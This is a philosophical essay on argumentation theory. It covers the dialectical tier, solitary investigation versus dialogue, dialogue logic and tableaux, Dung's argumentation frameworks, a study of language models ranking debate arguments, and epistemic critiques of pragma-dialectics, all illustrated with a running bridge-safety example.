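Much solitary dialectic takes place in writing. In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*, the logician Ralph Johnson (2002) divides a full written argument into two parts. The *illative core* gives the reasons for the conclusion, and in the *dialectical tier* the arguer answers objections and deals with alternative positions. Johnson and his colleague J. Anthony Blair came to this idea through teaching. In the late 1960s their students wanted help with the arguments of the day, but the textbooks defined a good argument as a valid one with true premises, which leaves out how well the arguer has dealt with the other side.

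Johnson's main example is John Stuart Mill's defense of free expression in *On Liberty*. Mill argues that anyone who silences a discussion assumes their own infallibility. He then states at length the objection that a government assumes no more infallibility when it forbids error than when it does anything else on its own judgment. Mill answers that it assumes much more. As far as Johnson can tell, Mill is replying to what he imagines someone might say, not to any particular person.

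Govier (1998), in *Arguing Forever?*, found that the proposal faces an infinite regress, which she later called "a staircase that mounts forever". If every argument needs replies to objections, and each reply is itself an argument, then each reply also needs replies to the objections against it.

Johnson gives three answers:

1. He requires a dialectical tier only of the paradigm case of argument, not of every argument. (He admits that his earlier book was confusing on this point.)
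2. Premises raise the same problem, since each could need a further premise, and whatever stops that regress should stop this one.
3. A clearer account of what the arguer owes would limit the number of replies.

The first answer doesn't help Johnson much. As he acknowledges in a note, Hans Hansen pointed out that the regress can still start in the cases where Johnson does require a dialectical tier. The second answer only promises a solution. The third is more useful, and Johnson develops it by asking how Mill could have gone wrong. Mill could have misstated the objection, answered it badly, or chosen the wrong objection to answer. So a good dialectical tier must be accurate, adequate and appropriate.

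Logicians already know a fair amount about accuracy and adequacy, but Johnson says that appropriateness is unexplored. Other theorists have suggested how to decide which objections an arguer should answer. Agnes van Rees, a pragma-dialectician, says that arguers need to answer only the actual or anticipated objections of the opponent they are trying to convince. This works face to face, but a writer often doesn't know who the readers will be. Michael Leff thinks that nobody can settle the matter in advance because it depends on the situation. Govier proposes that arguers answer the salient objections, an idea Johnson likes but thinks needs more explanation. He also wonders whether arguers may choose the objections that interest them, but this would let an engineer who already wants the bridge shut ignore strong objections to closing it.

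Most of these suggestions are about persuading an audience. *How Critical Is The Dialectical Tier?* (2010) instead connects the tier with critically testing the thesis. For that purpose, a natural way to weigh an objection is by how much it would change the conclusion if it were sound. An objection that would justify reopening the bridge needs an answer even if no reader would raise it.

In *Investigations And The Critical Discussion Model*, Blair offers a rule for when to stop. He gives every argument a weak presumption, so it stands until someone has a reason against it, and doubt alone doesn't count as a reason. If the engineer discounts the load test because of its date, she doesn't have to defend that reply against objections nobody has raised. But she must look for them, and if she finds arguments on both sides of a question, the presumptions cancel out and she must examine both. This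 rule removes the infinite obligation but doesn't tell her how long to look. Blair says only that an investigation can go through as many rounds as resources allow.

### Does the opponent have to exist?

In *Dialectics and the Macrostructure of Arguments* (1991), James Freeman explains how the parts of an argument fit together by imagining a challenger who questions the arguer. Francisca Snoeck Henkemans gave a similar account in 1992, using pragma-dialectics. On her account, if the challenger doubts a premise, the arguer gives a reason for it, and the argument becomes a chain. If the challenger finds the premise insufficient, the arguer adds another reason to supplement it.

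Finocchiaro (1998), in *A Critique Of The Dialectical Approach*, thinks that such accounts are mostly right but draws a different lesson from them. The challenger's questions are nearly all requests to evaluate something, such as whether a premise is acceptable or sufficient. For Finocchiaro, then, the purpose of the dialogue is to bring out an evaluation. If arguers can do this by imagining the objections, they don't need the dialogue, and to call their thinking an internal dialogue is "just a manner of speaking". (He had already argued that formal dialogue games and one-person proofs are essentially two ways of talking about the same thing.)

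He tests this idea on *The Federalist Papers*, the essays in which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay urged Americans to ratify the Constitution. Madison argues that a large republic is better than a small one at preventing a majority from oppressing everyone else:

1. A smaller society contains fewer distinct parties and interests.
2. The fewer there are, the more often one of them will be a majority.
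3. A small majority in a small area can more easily agree on a plan of oppression and carry it out.
4. In a large republic, a majority is therefore less likely to share a motive for oppression, and will find it harder to act together if it has one.

Madison adds that people with dishonest aims distrust one another, especially when a plan needs many of them. Finocchiaro thinks a reader can work out how these claims support one another without imagining a questioner. One can also describe the structure as answers to a challenger, but he suspects this description makes sense only after the reader has found the structure by other means.

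Hamilton's opening essay causes more trouble for the dialogue account. Snoeck Henkemans holds that an arguer gives several independent arguments for one conclusion after accepting a criticism of an earlier argument. Finocchiaro counts five independent arguments that Hamilton announces for the Constitution. Hamilton announces several because no single argument is enough, not because he thinks any has failed.

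Finocchiaro also uses Madison to distinguish two versions of the dialectical approach. In the strong version, answering objections is an essential part of arguing, while in the weak version it is only part of evaluating the issue completely. Suppose a critic faults Madison's argument for ignoring the separation of powers, which the Constitution allegedly violates by letting the executive appoint federal judges. Madison answers this objection in another essay, *The Federalist* No. 47. Finocchiaro considers the criticism almost worthless because it shows only that the argument about size does not settle the whole question, which Madison would readily have granted.

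The example supports the weak version, but it is a rather easy case because the objection about judges concerns the Constitution and doesn't affect the reasoning about size. Suppose Madison had known of an objection that did, such as that a large republic makes it easier for a determined minority to seize power. Leaving it out would have made his argument worse.

In a later paper, *Dialectics, Evaluation, and Argument*, Finocchiaro distinguishes three definitions of argument. Johnson's strong definition requires both supporting reasons and replies to objections. Finocchiaro prefers a moderate definition, which he finds in the philosopher Alvin Goldman and which requires only one or the other. A "hyper dialectical" definition requires only replies to objections. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think comes close to fitting this last definition, since its case rests mainly on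 answers to nine objections.

Johnson says that arguers must answer objections because they aim at rational persuasion. Finocchiaro replies that a proof in Euclid persuades people rationally without answering any, as Mill had observed, so the need to answer objections must also come from controversy. This seems right, and it means that the engineer needs a dialectical tier even if she has nobody to persuade, because there is evidence on both sides of the question about the bridge and she could easily get it wrong.

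Goldman gives a reason to think the extra work is worthwhile. He proposes that a larger body of evidence is generally a better guide to the truth than only part of it, provided that the evidence is true and people interpret it correctly. Last night's forecast of rain is a reason to expect rain, but the forecast together with this morning's correction is a better guide. Goldman admits that he has no proof of this principle. The condition about interpretation also matters a great deal, since people who disagree about a bridge will often disagree about what the evidence indicates.

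### Weighing reasons when both survive

Answering objections gets rid of bad arguments, but a person may still have good ones on both sides. Marraud (2024), in *The Logical Perspective in Pragma-dialectics*, explains why this case is different by distinguishing three ways to counter an argument:

- To *object* is to reject a premise. One doctor says that a patient has a streptococcal infection and so presumably needs penicillin. A colleague replies that nobody has done the clinical tests.
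- To *rebut* is to deny that the premises support the conclusion. A physician opposes assisted suicide because the Hippocratic Oath forbids it. A critic replies that the oath suited its own time and may not suit every situation now.
- To *refute* is to leave the premises alone and give an argument, at least as strong, for an incompatible conclusion. The colleague replies that the patient is allergic to penicillin.

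In the bridge example, the point about the date of the load test is a rebuttal. The engineer grants that the bridge passed but denies that this is a reason to trust it with heavier lorries. The load test would refute the argument from the cracks only if it were at least as strong, and she has to compare the two to find out.

Marraud thinks that most logicians cannot describe this comparison because they treat logic as a theory of inferences. In such a theory, a conclusion either follows from some premises or does not. He proposes to treat logic as a theory of reasons, which can be better or worse. The infection is still a reason for penicillin after the doctors learn of the allergy, although it no longer decides the treatment. On this view, people should draw their conclusion from all the considerations together, not from any one argument.

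The strength of a reason also depends on circumstances that people normally leave out of the premises. A guest who says "I'm so tired that I must be boring company" usually has a good reason to go home. The reason is weaker if the guest and the host will not see each other again for a long time.

Marraud wants pragma-dialecticians to add rules for weighing, which a critical discussion lacks, but he doesn't say what those rules should be. He argues well that the engineer must compare the cracks with the load test, but he gives her no way to measure one against the other.

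### The engineer's written assessment

Blair describes how someone might make such a comparison through an *epistemic investigation*, an attempt to find out how well justified a claim is. It has five elements, which need not come in a fixed order. The investigator collects the arguments for and against each possible answer, looks for criticisms of them and replies to the criticisms, and repairs or drops the arguments that fail. The investigator may also reword an answer that turns out to be wrong as it stands, and judges how well supported each answer is.

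Suppose that the council asks its engineer what to do about the bridge, and that she has no opinion yet. Her notes might look like this:

| Consideration | Best criticism she can think of | Her assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The inspection found cracks | Cracks on the surface alone might not matter | The bridge manual lists this kind as a warning sign, so this is a strong reason to restrict traffic |
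| The bridge passed its load test | The test predates today's heavier lorries | This is some reason to trust the bridge with lighter lorries, and very little reason to trust it with heavier ones |
| A closure would send lorries past a school | A narrower ban would divert fewer of them | This is a reason to choose the narrowest ban that is safe |

She began with two possible answers, closing the bridge to lorries or leaving it open. Her notes lead her to a third, which is to ban only lorries heavier than those in the load test until the bridge is retested. She adds that she doesn't know whether the cracks appeared before or after the test. If they appeared afterwards, the test is a poor guide even to lighter lorries, and the case for full closure is stronger.

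Her assessment includes the load test, which never came up in the critical discussion, with the reason to discount it and an estimate of how much weight it should still carry. It also includes a compromise that neither party proposed and a fact that would change her mind. If she had changed her standpoint halfway through the critical discussion, she would have lost on the original one and had to start again with the new one.

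But the firm has not agreed to anything in these notes. In the discussion it accepted the inspection report as common ground and could not take that back, whereas now it may reject the report. Nor has anyone pressed the engineer to state her assumptions. She chose the weights in the last column, and a colleague who cared more about the school might reasonably recommend something else. She can show the colleague how she reached her judgment, but they have no agreed procedure for settling the disagreement.

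### Is thinking alone a discussion with oneself?

Pragma-dialecticians tend to apply the model of a critical discussion to argument in general. Blair thinks investigations are an exception. The engineer began with a question, not with a standpoint that somebody doubted. She was not trying to convince anybody, and she looked for arguments against the ones she had just found.

The rules also differ. A proponent must defend an argument even against doubts offered without reasons, but an investigator need not. An investigator may use any evidence that survives scrutiny, even if no one agreed to it beforehand, and has no motive for what pragma-dialecticians call strategic maneuvering, such as framing the topic to suit one's own side.

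Blair imagines defenders of the model replying that someone who is trying to decide what to believe is of two minds, and so is in effect two people who disagree. Lewinski and Blair (2011), in *Monologue, dilogue or polylogue*, cite two writers with similar views. Deanna Kuhn calls solitary reasoning "interiorized dialogic argument", and Krabbe says that an argument always involves two roles, even when only one person is speaking and the opponent's role remains implicit.

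Blair answers that someone of two minds has no opinion yet, rather than two. The engineer sees some merit in both closing the bridge and keeping it open, and is committed to neither. People can disagree with what they used to think, but not with themselves at a single moment. Blair also reverses the comparison, saying that several people who investigate together are doing what one investigator does, with more resources.

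This answers the claim about two minds, but not Krabbe's point, which is about roles rather than opinions. Blair himself says that the investigator plays both protagonist and antagonist, and that an investigation can be analyzed as a series of critical discussions, one for each hypothesis and each disputed argument. That works only if the analyst drops much of what makes the critical discussion model distinctive, including the assumption that the parties are committed to opposite positions. The general pattern of arguments for and against that remains fits the engineer's notes and her exchange with the firm equally well.

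Govier raises a more practical objection to the idea of a discussion with oneself. She says that dialogue requires real interaction, and that we have nobody else to interact with when we are alone. When the engineer imagines a haulage firm questioning her, she can draw only on what she already knows, and the questions end when she stops thinking of them. Blair makes a related point about what he calls *solo arguments*, such as scholarly books, in which no critic can force the author to address an issue the critic thinks important.

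Finocchiaro claimed that dialogue is dispensable if the arguer can imagine the objections. Psychologists have tested how well people do this. How well the engineer can do it depends partly on what she has had the chance to learn. For example, one of the firm's drivers may have felt the deck move under a loaded lorry last winter. That would be a strong reason to close the bridge, but she is unlikely to think of it, however fairly she argues against herself.

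## Is a two-sided debate the same thing as one person's calculation?

Finocchiaro's claim that dialogue is dispensable has a precise version for deductive arguments, whose conclusions must be true if their premises are. Logicians have written exact rules for debating such arguments and for testing them on one's own, and have proved that the two methods give the same results.

The debate is *dialogue logic*, which the German philosophers Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed in the late 1950s and the 1960s. A proponent states a thesis, an opponent challenges it, and they take turns. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022), the form of a statement determines how the other player may challenge it:

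| Statement | Challenge | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | Choose X or Y and ask for it | State the one requested |
| X or Y | Ask for one of them | State either one |
| If X then Y | State X | State Y |
| Not X | State X | None |

These rules apply equally to both players, but what logicians call the copy-cat rule restricts only the proponent. A statement is *elementary* if it contains no logical words, such as "the bridge has cracks". The proponent may make an elementary statement only if the opponent has already made it, and so cannot rely on any fact that the opponent might dispute. The encyclopedia traces the idea to Plato's *Gorgias*. A player who has no move left loses, and limits on repetition ensure that every game ends.

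The solitary method is the *semantic tableau*, a pencil-and-paper test that the Dutch logician Evert Beth published in 1955. The user tries to describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. They draw a line down a page and write the premises on the left, under "true", and the conclusion on the right, under "false". Then they break each statement into its parts. If the same elementary statement appears in both columns, the situation is impossible and the inference is valid.

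### The same steps in two notations

In *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation*, Lumer uses a tableau to test the inference from *p* to "if *q* then *p*". For example, *p* could be "the bridge has cracks" and *q* "it is raining". Here is his test beside a dialogue in which the opponent concedes the premise at the start:

| Step | Tableau | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write *p* under "true" | The opponent concedes *p* |
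| 2 | Write "if *q* then *p*" under "false" | The proponent states "if *q* then *p*" |
| 3 | It is false only if *q* is true, so write *q* under "true" | The opponent challenges it by stating *q* |
| 4 | It is false only if *p* is false, so write *p* under "false" | The proponent replies with *p*, which the opponent has conceded |
| Result | *p* is in both columns, so the inference is valid | The opponent has no move, so the proponent wins |

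The "true" column contains only statements by the opponent, and the "false" column only statements by the proponent. This makes sense if we think of the opponent as trying to describe a counterexample. The opponent states what would be true in it, and the proponent wins by showing that the description contradicts itself. According to Lumer, Lorenzen originally admitted that his notation was identical to Beth's apart from the question marks.

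One game was enough in this example because the opponent had only one possible challenge, but usually one game isn't enough. Suppose the thesis is "the bridge has cracks, and if it has cracks then it has cracks". If the opponent asks for the second half, the proponent states it, the opponent challenges it by stating that the bridge has cracks, and the proponent repeats this and wins. But the thesis is not a truth of logic, since the bridge may be sound. The opponent should have asked for the first half, because the copy-cat rule would have stopped the proponent from stating it.

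Winning one game therefore proves very little. A thesis is valid when the proponent has a *winning strategy*, a plan that wins whatever the opponent does. The tableau has an equivalent requirement. An "and" statement is false if either half is false, so the page splits into two branches and the person must check both. The branch for the first half contains no contradiction, so the thesis fails the test. One person's calculation corresponds to all the possible debates about a thesis rather than to a single one.

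Walter Felscher proved in 1985 that any formula in intuitionistic logic has a tableau proof exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy for it. Intuitionistic logic is stricter than classical logic, and many constructive mathematicians use it. Nicolas Clerbout proved the same result for classical logic in 2014, with rules that guarantee that every game ends. To turn a winning strategy into a tableau, one removes most of the challenges, and the labels "opponent" and "proponent" then mean only "true" and "false".

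Whether a debate follows classical or intuitionistic logic depends on a rule about which challenges players may answer. Suppose the thesis is "the bridge has cracks or it does not", and the opponent challenges the proponent to choose a half. The proponent cannot state the first half, because the opponent hasn't, and so states the second. The opponent challenges this by stating that the bridge has cracks. Under the intuitionistic rules, players may answer only the latest unanswered challenge, so the proponent has no move left and loses. The classical rules let the proponent answer the first challenge again and say that the bridge has cracks, because the opponent has now said so. The rules for "or" and "not" are the same in both games. Someone who thinks that logic is really about debate can fairly cite this example, although a person working alone can also choose between classical and intuitionistic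 tableaux.

### One theorem, two lessons

Else Barth and Erik Krabbe published a broader result in *From Axiom to Dialogue* (1982). According to Finocchiaro, they showed that formal dialogue is equivalent to three standard methods of logic: deriving theorems from axioms, natural deduction (which uses rules of inference instead of axioms), and checking whether a formula is true under every interpretation.

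To judge by their title, Barth and Krabbe took this as a reason to regard dialogue as the basic form of logic. Finocchiaro replies that the equivalence works both ways, so if the solitary methods gain the merits of dialogue, dialogue gains their limitations. Lumer goes further, saying that dialogue logic contains "nothing really dialogical", because its rules prescribe every step so closely that one person can play both sides. He also thinks some of the moves would be absurd in a real discussion. If I say the bridge has no cracks, you would naturally ask how I know, but the rules only let you reply that it has cracks.

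The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* makes a similar objection to challenges to "and". It compares the proponent to a student in an oral exam who has to prove two things. If the examiner chooses one and asks only for that, this looks more like help than an attack. Its larger objection is that Lorenzen never explained what the proponent achieves by winning. He claimed that his games justified both classical and intuitionistic logic, but a game can justify a logic only if the players have an intelligible reason to want to win.

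Wilfrid Hodges and Krabbe took opposite sides on this question in a joint paper. Hodges argued that games give logicians helpful metaphors and representations but don't really explain logical ideas, while Krabbe set out to defend Lorenzen's dialogues.

Proving two things equivalent doesn't show which is more basic, so the theorem supports neither lesson about the nature of logic. But it does show that one careful person with a pencil could establish anything that two perfect players could establish by a purely logical debate. Lumer slightly overstates the case, because the players do have choices, but one person can work through them all in turn.

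### An opponent built into the method

There may still be a historical reason why logic is so easy to describe as a debate. Dutilh Novaes (2015), in *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction*, argues that deduction began as an exchange between two people and later absorbed one of them. She calls the two roles Prover and Skeptic. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises and then states what follows from them. Skeptic has three kinds of move, and each corresponds to a feature of written proofs:

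- Skeptic grants premises for the sake of argument, just as the reader of a proof accepts its assumptions without having to believe them.
- Skeptic offers a counterexample when a step does not strictly follow. In a correct proof every step must follow, so Prover has a winning strategy.
- Skeptic asks for clarification when Prover goes too fast, which is why a good proof proceeds in small steps.

Prover and Skeptic compete, if at all, over the first two of these, but they cooperate on the third. Suppose Prover gets Skeptic to grant the axioms of number theory and then announces Fermat's Last Theorem. No counterexample exists, because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, but nobody would learn anything from this "proof". A Prover who only wanted to win would always skip the intermediate steps in this way.

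Dutilh Novaes draws the history from Reviel Netz's work on Greek mathematics. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates shows how to double a square by talking someone through it. In Euclid's *Elements*, only Prover speaks, and the method requires the writer to do Skeptic's job by making each step immune to counterexamples and clear enough for the intended reader. Dutilh Novaes concludes that a proof both is and is not a dialogue.

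A commenter on her post objected that it was unclear whether her account was about where proofs came from or what they are. The commenter argued that the claim that proofs are literally dialogues would be false, and the claim that dialogue is only a useful way to think about them would add little. She replied that the origins of a practice influence its nature, and that proofs keep enough features of the dialogues they came from to count as dialogues in a weak sense. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, Dutilh Novaes likewise holds that these origins are still visible in how people practise deduction.

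The historical story seems plausible, and it is compatible with Finocchiaro's view that one person is enough. But it also shows that a solitary prover has to guess whether each step will be clear to readers. Clarity, unlike validity, depends on the audience, and a writer can easily misjudge it without a reader to ask.

### Arguments that attack one another

New facts can undo the engineer's conclusions about the bridge, so the arguments for them are not proofs. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to calculate with arguments of this kind. His *abstract argumentation framework* has only two parts, a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others. It is abstract because it ignores the content of the arguments. One can draw it as a graph, with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack.

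Dung defined several ways to decide which arguments to accept. The most cautious gives the *grounded extension*, which for a finite set of arguments one can find as follows:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The accepted arguments are the grounded extension. Any argument that is neither accepted nor rejected remains undecided.

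In the matching game, the proponent puts forward an argument, and each player in turn must attack the argument the other has just played. The proponent may not repeat an argument. A player who cannot move loses, whereas in Prakken's protocol a debater loses only by conceding or retracting. In the bridge example, B (the load test) attacks A (the cracks), and C (the age of the test) attacks B.

| Step | Calculation | Game |
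|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing attacks C, so accept it | The engineer plays A |
| 2 | C attacks B, so reject B | The firm plays B |
| 3 | B was A's only attacker, so accept A | The engineer plays C, and the firm has no move |

The calculation works from C back to A and the game works from A out to C, but A is accepted in both. The two methods always give the same result because the proponent has a winning strategy for an argument exactly when that argument belongs to the grounded extension.

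To see why, suppose first that the calculation accepts the proponent's argument. Every argument that attacks it is then attacked in turn by one that the calculation accepted earlier. The proponent can always reply with one of these, and so never has to repeat an argument. The replies eventually reach an argument that nothing attacks, and the opponent has no move left.

Now suppose the calculation doesn't accept the proponent's argument. Then at least one of its attackers has no accepted attacker. If the opponent plays that attacker, the proponent can reply only with arguments that the calculation doesn't accept either, and the opponent can answer each of them in the same way. The proponent cannot repeat an argument, so if the number of arguments is finite, the proponent eventually runs out of replies.

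The two methods also agree when there is no clear answer. Suppose that the load test was recent, so C is not available, and that the argument from the cracks (A) and the argument from the test (B) attack each other. The calculation cannot start, because every argument has an attacker, so both remain undecided. In the game, the engineer plays A, the firm plays B, and the engineer loses because she can't play A again. The firm would lose in the same way if it had to defend B. This avoids the awkward result that can arise in a critical discussion, where both sides could win and end up committed to incompatible standpoints.

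But the calculation does not help the engineer weigh the cracks against the test. If she thinks the cracks are the stronger reason, she has to remove the arrow from B to A before she starts calculating. Even in the original example, drawing that arrow presupposes that passing a load test would be a good enough answer to the cracks. Most of the weighing that Marraud wanted logicians to study happens while someone is drawing the graph.

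### What the match depends on

The agreement between the game and the calculation depends on three assumptions: both players know the same fixed stock of arguments, they agree about which arguments attack which, and they play perfectly. Any of these assumptions can be false in a real debate.

Suppose the engineer doesn't know that the load test is out of date. She plays A, the firm plays B, and she has no reply, so the firm wins. Anyone who knew all three arguments would still accept A. But she would have done no better alone, because a calculation with only A and B rejects A as well. What matters is who knows which arguments:

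| What the two sides know | The engineer calculates alone | She debates the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both know A, B and C | She accepts A | She wins |
| She knows A and B; the firm knows all three | She rejects A | She loses, because the firm has no reason to mention C |
| She knows only A; the firm knows A and B | She accepts A | She loses |

In the last row, the engineer reaches the right answer alone because she has never heard of the load test, and she abandons it in the debate because the firm tells her only half of the story. If the test had been recent and decisive, she would have reached the wrong answer alone, and the firm would have corrected her. So an opponent can improve the result by bringing in arguments that the proponent lacks, but this isn't guaranteed, and an opponent who wants to win will bring in only the arguments that help its own side.

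The players may also disagree about whether one argument attacks another. The firm might accept that lorries have become heavier but say the test's age doesn't matter because the test left a wide safety margin. It would then be denying that there is an arrow from C to B. The players could add the safety margin to the graph as a new argument, D, which attacks C. But the engineer may doubt that D answers C, and the game has no move for saying so.

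Finally, a player can have a winning strategy and still lose. Suppose the engineer knows C but instead responds to the load test by claiming that it covered only the northern span. If the report shows that the test covered both spans, the firm produces it and wins. The rules don't allow her to go back and try C. Theorems about winning strategies, including those proved about AI debate, therefore do not predict who will win a particular debate.

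Good play also becomes harder when players don't know what the other side has. *Logic and Games* gives the example of a game in which one player picks 0 or 1, and the other picks a number without seeing the first choice and wins if the two match. Neither player has a winning strategy. In finite games without draws, one player is certain to have a winning strategy only if both can see everything that has happened so far. An engineer who must choose between two replies without knowing which the firm can answer is in much the same position as the guesser.

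Debate and solitary calculation are therefore equivalent once the arguments and attacks have been set out. In practice, any difference in their answers comes from how people find the arguments and how well they use them.

### Can language models recover the structure of a debate?

A computer can easily find a grounded extension if it has the graph. People listening to a debate get only the words and have to work out which arguments attack which. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested whether language models could do this well enough to rank the arguments as a formal method would.

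The study compared the models with QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate), which gives each argument a score instead of accepting or rejecting it. QuAD also allows one argument to support another. Every argument in the study started at 0.5. An attack multiplies an argument's score by one minus the attacker's score, so a weak attack does less damage than a strong one. In the bridge example, nothing attacks C, which stays at 0.5. B falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and A to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, so the order from strongest to weakest is C, A, B. The grounded extension accepts A fully because C defeats B, whereas in QuAD the load test still lowers A's score.

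The debates came from the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*, whose three acts contain 39, 33 and 11 arguments, and from DebatePedia, an online encyclopedia of arguments for and against. The 19 DebatePedia debates had about 13 arguments each. The researchers removed all information about which arguments attacked or supported others, listed the arguments in their original order, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B to rank them.

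The researchers measured agreement with QuAD by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With plain instructions, the models averaged only 0.11 on both collections. The models did best when given three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, reaching 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play, but they still did worse on the play's two long acts (0.33 and 0.28) than on the short one (0.43).

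In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing which ones attacked or supported which. Shuffling doesn't affect QuAD's scores, but with the best instructions Llama's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Sanayei and colleagues conclude that models rely more on the flow of the conversation than on the structure of the arguments. That seems right for this model, although order is a sensible clue, since real speakers usually reply to what was just said.

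A low correlation does not necessarily mean poor judgment, either. Because every argument starts at 0.5, QuAD scores a silly argument that nobody answered higher than a good one that drew an objection. The models were instructed to consider logical strength as well as the relations between arguments, so a model that marked down the silly argument would have followed its instructions but agreed less with QuAD.

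The researchers also asked the models to list the attacks and supports, which tests more directly whether they understood the debate. Each list's score combined the share of its links that were correct with the share of the real links it included, with 1 being perfect. When given three worked examples, the models averaged 0.71 on DebatePedia and 0.56 on the play. Their rankings tended to be closer to QuAD's under the instructions that helped them find more of the links. All four models are now well behind the best ones, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

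## Does following the rules make the conclusion true or well supported?

A debate and a solitary calculation can give the same answer and both be wrong. Dung's method takes the arguments as given, and a critical discussion starts from whatever premises the two parties happen to share. Siegel and Biro (2010), in *The pragma-dialectician’s dilemma*, restate an objection to this that they have pressed since the early 1990s. It is an *epistemic* objection, meaning that it concerns knowledge and justified belief. One can set it out as follows:

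1. The rules let the parties use any premise and any method of inference that both of them accept.
2. Two people can both accept a premise that they have no good reason to believe, or a method of inference that doesn't work.
3. So two people can obey every rule and end up agreeing on a conclusion that neither has good reason to believe.
4. An argument is good only if it gives good reason to believe its conclusion.
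5. So obeying the rules is not enough to make an argument good.

The usual example of a bad method is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is more likely to land tails after several heads in a row. Two gamblers who both reason this way can agree about the next toss without breaking any of their own rules.

In 1992, Siegel and Biro gave an example of bad premises that Garssen and van Laar (2010) quote and then answer in *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges*. Two voters both believe that the most handsome candidate should win an election. They disagree about who that is, discuss it properly, and settle on candidate C. In *Rationality, Reasonableness, And Critical Rationalism*, Siegel and Biro (2006) imagine two racist white voters, one of whom plans to vote for a Black candidate who reminds him of his father. He changes his mind when the other voter brings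 up what they both think about Black people's abilities. This resolves their disagreement, but their shared prejudice was never a reason to vote either way.

### Two faulty inspection reports

The engineer and the haulage firm agreed at the start of their discussion to rely on the inspection report. Suppose the inspector mixed up two files, and the cracks are in a different bridge. The discussion would still go the same way, because the firm may not deny an agreed starting point, and the council would close a sound bridge.

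This shows that the rules don't guarantee a true conclusion, which is less than Siegel and Biro want to show. They say that even a good argument can't be expected to establish that its conclusion is true, because people are sometimes justified in believing a falsehood. Inspection reports are usually right, so if neither party had reason to suspect this one, the engineer's belief in the cracks was reasonable even though it was false.

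The objection depends on a case where the report is worse. Suppose both parties know that the inspector never left the office and guessed at the cracks from the age of the bridge. They still include the report in their shared premises because it is the only one they have. The discussion again goes exactly as before because the rules don't distinguish between the two reports, although anyone asking how well the evidence supports closing the bridge would do so at once.

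A well-supported claim can also lose under the rules. Suppose the engineer has careful measurements showing that the deck is sagging, but the firm doesn't trust her instruments and won't agree on a way to check them. If she can't defend closing the bridge using only premises the firm accepts, she has to retract her standpoint. Lumer (2012), in *The Epistemic Inferiority of Pragma-Dialectics*, calls this a dictatorship of the ignorant. Botting (2010), in *A Pragma-Dialectical Default on the Question of Truth*, defends pragma-dialectics but agrees that the rule is too strict here, and would let her put forward premises that the firm hasn't accepted. He correctly points out that retracting a standpoint is not the same as accepting its opposite, but the council could still keep the bridge open because she lost.

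### From agreement to justified agreement

Goldman's example of a mediator who works on the more pliable party is a problem for anyone who wants agreement for its own sake. In *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation*, Lumer adds other quick ways to reach agreement, such as rhetorical tricks, a series of friendly offers, and giving up one's own opinion. Giving up one's opinion works especially well if only what people say counts.

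Van Eemeren and Grootendorst reject this. They require the parties to use premises, inferences and logic, and Lumer thinks these requirements make sense only for someone who cares whether the conclusion is true. He therefore regards the theory as an incoherent mixture of two aims. This seems a little unfair, because van Eemeren and Grootendorst also say that they value testing above agreement, and Botting likewise prefers a well-tested standpoint on which the parties still disagree to an untested agreement. But given the case of the mediator, van Eemeren and Grootendorst still have to explain what the testing is for.

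Lumer's own answer starts from the claim that ending a disagreement is useful mainly because it gets rid of an error. If two people disagree about whether a bridge is safe, at least one of them is wrong, and people with false beliefs make bad decisions. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst had argued instead that people who don't resolve their disputes become intellectually isolated. Lumer replies that being right may mean being isolated, as it did for Galileo.

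He proposes that the parties aim at *justified consensus*, in which they agree on the conclusion and, ideally, on its justification. The justification would have to come from methods that lead to true, or at least probably true, beliefs. In the 2012 paper he separates two conditions that a good argument must meet. Its premises must be true and its inferences sound, and the person it addresses must have good reason to accept them. To convince the firm, the engineer then needs it to accept the inspection report, but its acceptance does not make the report correct.

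By that standard, even the innocent mix-up over the files is a failure, although nobody in the room could have known about it. The parties can aim at justified consensus, but they can't tell from inside the discussion whether they have reached it. Garssen and van Laar raise a related point when they ask who decides what counts as a known truth if the matter is contentious. Siegel and Biro answer that a theory of argument may use the idea of justified belief and leave its analysis to the theory of knowledge. That division of labor is fair, but Garssen and van Laar propose a rather similar one when they leave the assessment of premises to the scientific disciplines, and under either proposal the council still needs someone who knows about bridges.

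### Can a theory of testing do without good reasons?

Garssen and van Laar accept that the two voters who want a handsome candidate break no rule, and they think the rules should allow this. People need argument most when they have no agreed way of telling what is true. An onlooker who finds a premise absurd may be mistaken, and handsomeness might even be a sign of political strength. Anyone who wants to challenge a starting point can make it the subject of another discussion.

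Garssen and van Laar are stricter about inference. The parties must agree on a type of argument, and it must be one that helps them test claims, or they reach only a "pseudo-resolution". Their example is arguing for an action from its good consequences. This type of argument has a clear structure and clear critical questions, such as whether those consequences are better than the consequences of doing nothing. It therefore helps people find their mistakes if they already think that practical questions depend on consequences, but it might not help people who decide such questions by duty alone.

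But the gamblers can say much the same. They start from the belief that luck evens out. Their type of argument also has a clear structure and critical questions, such as whether the coin really did land heads five times. They think it helps them find mistakes. If a type of argument only has to be useful relative to what the parties already believe, this requirement doesn't seem to exclude the gambler's fallacy. If it has to be useful in some further sense, the parties must meet a standard they didn't choose.

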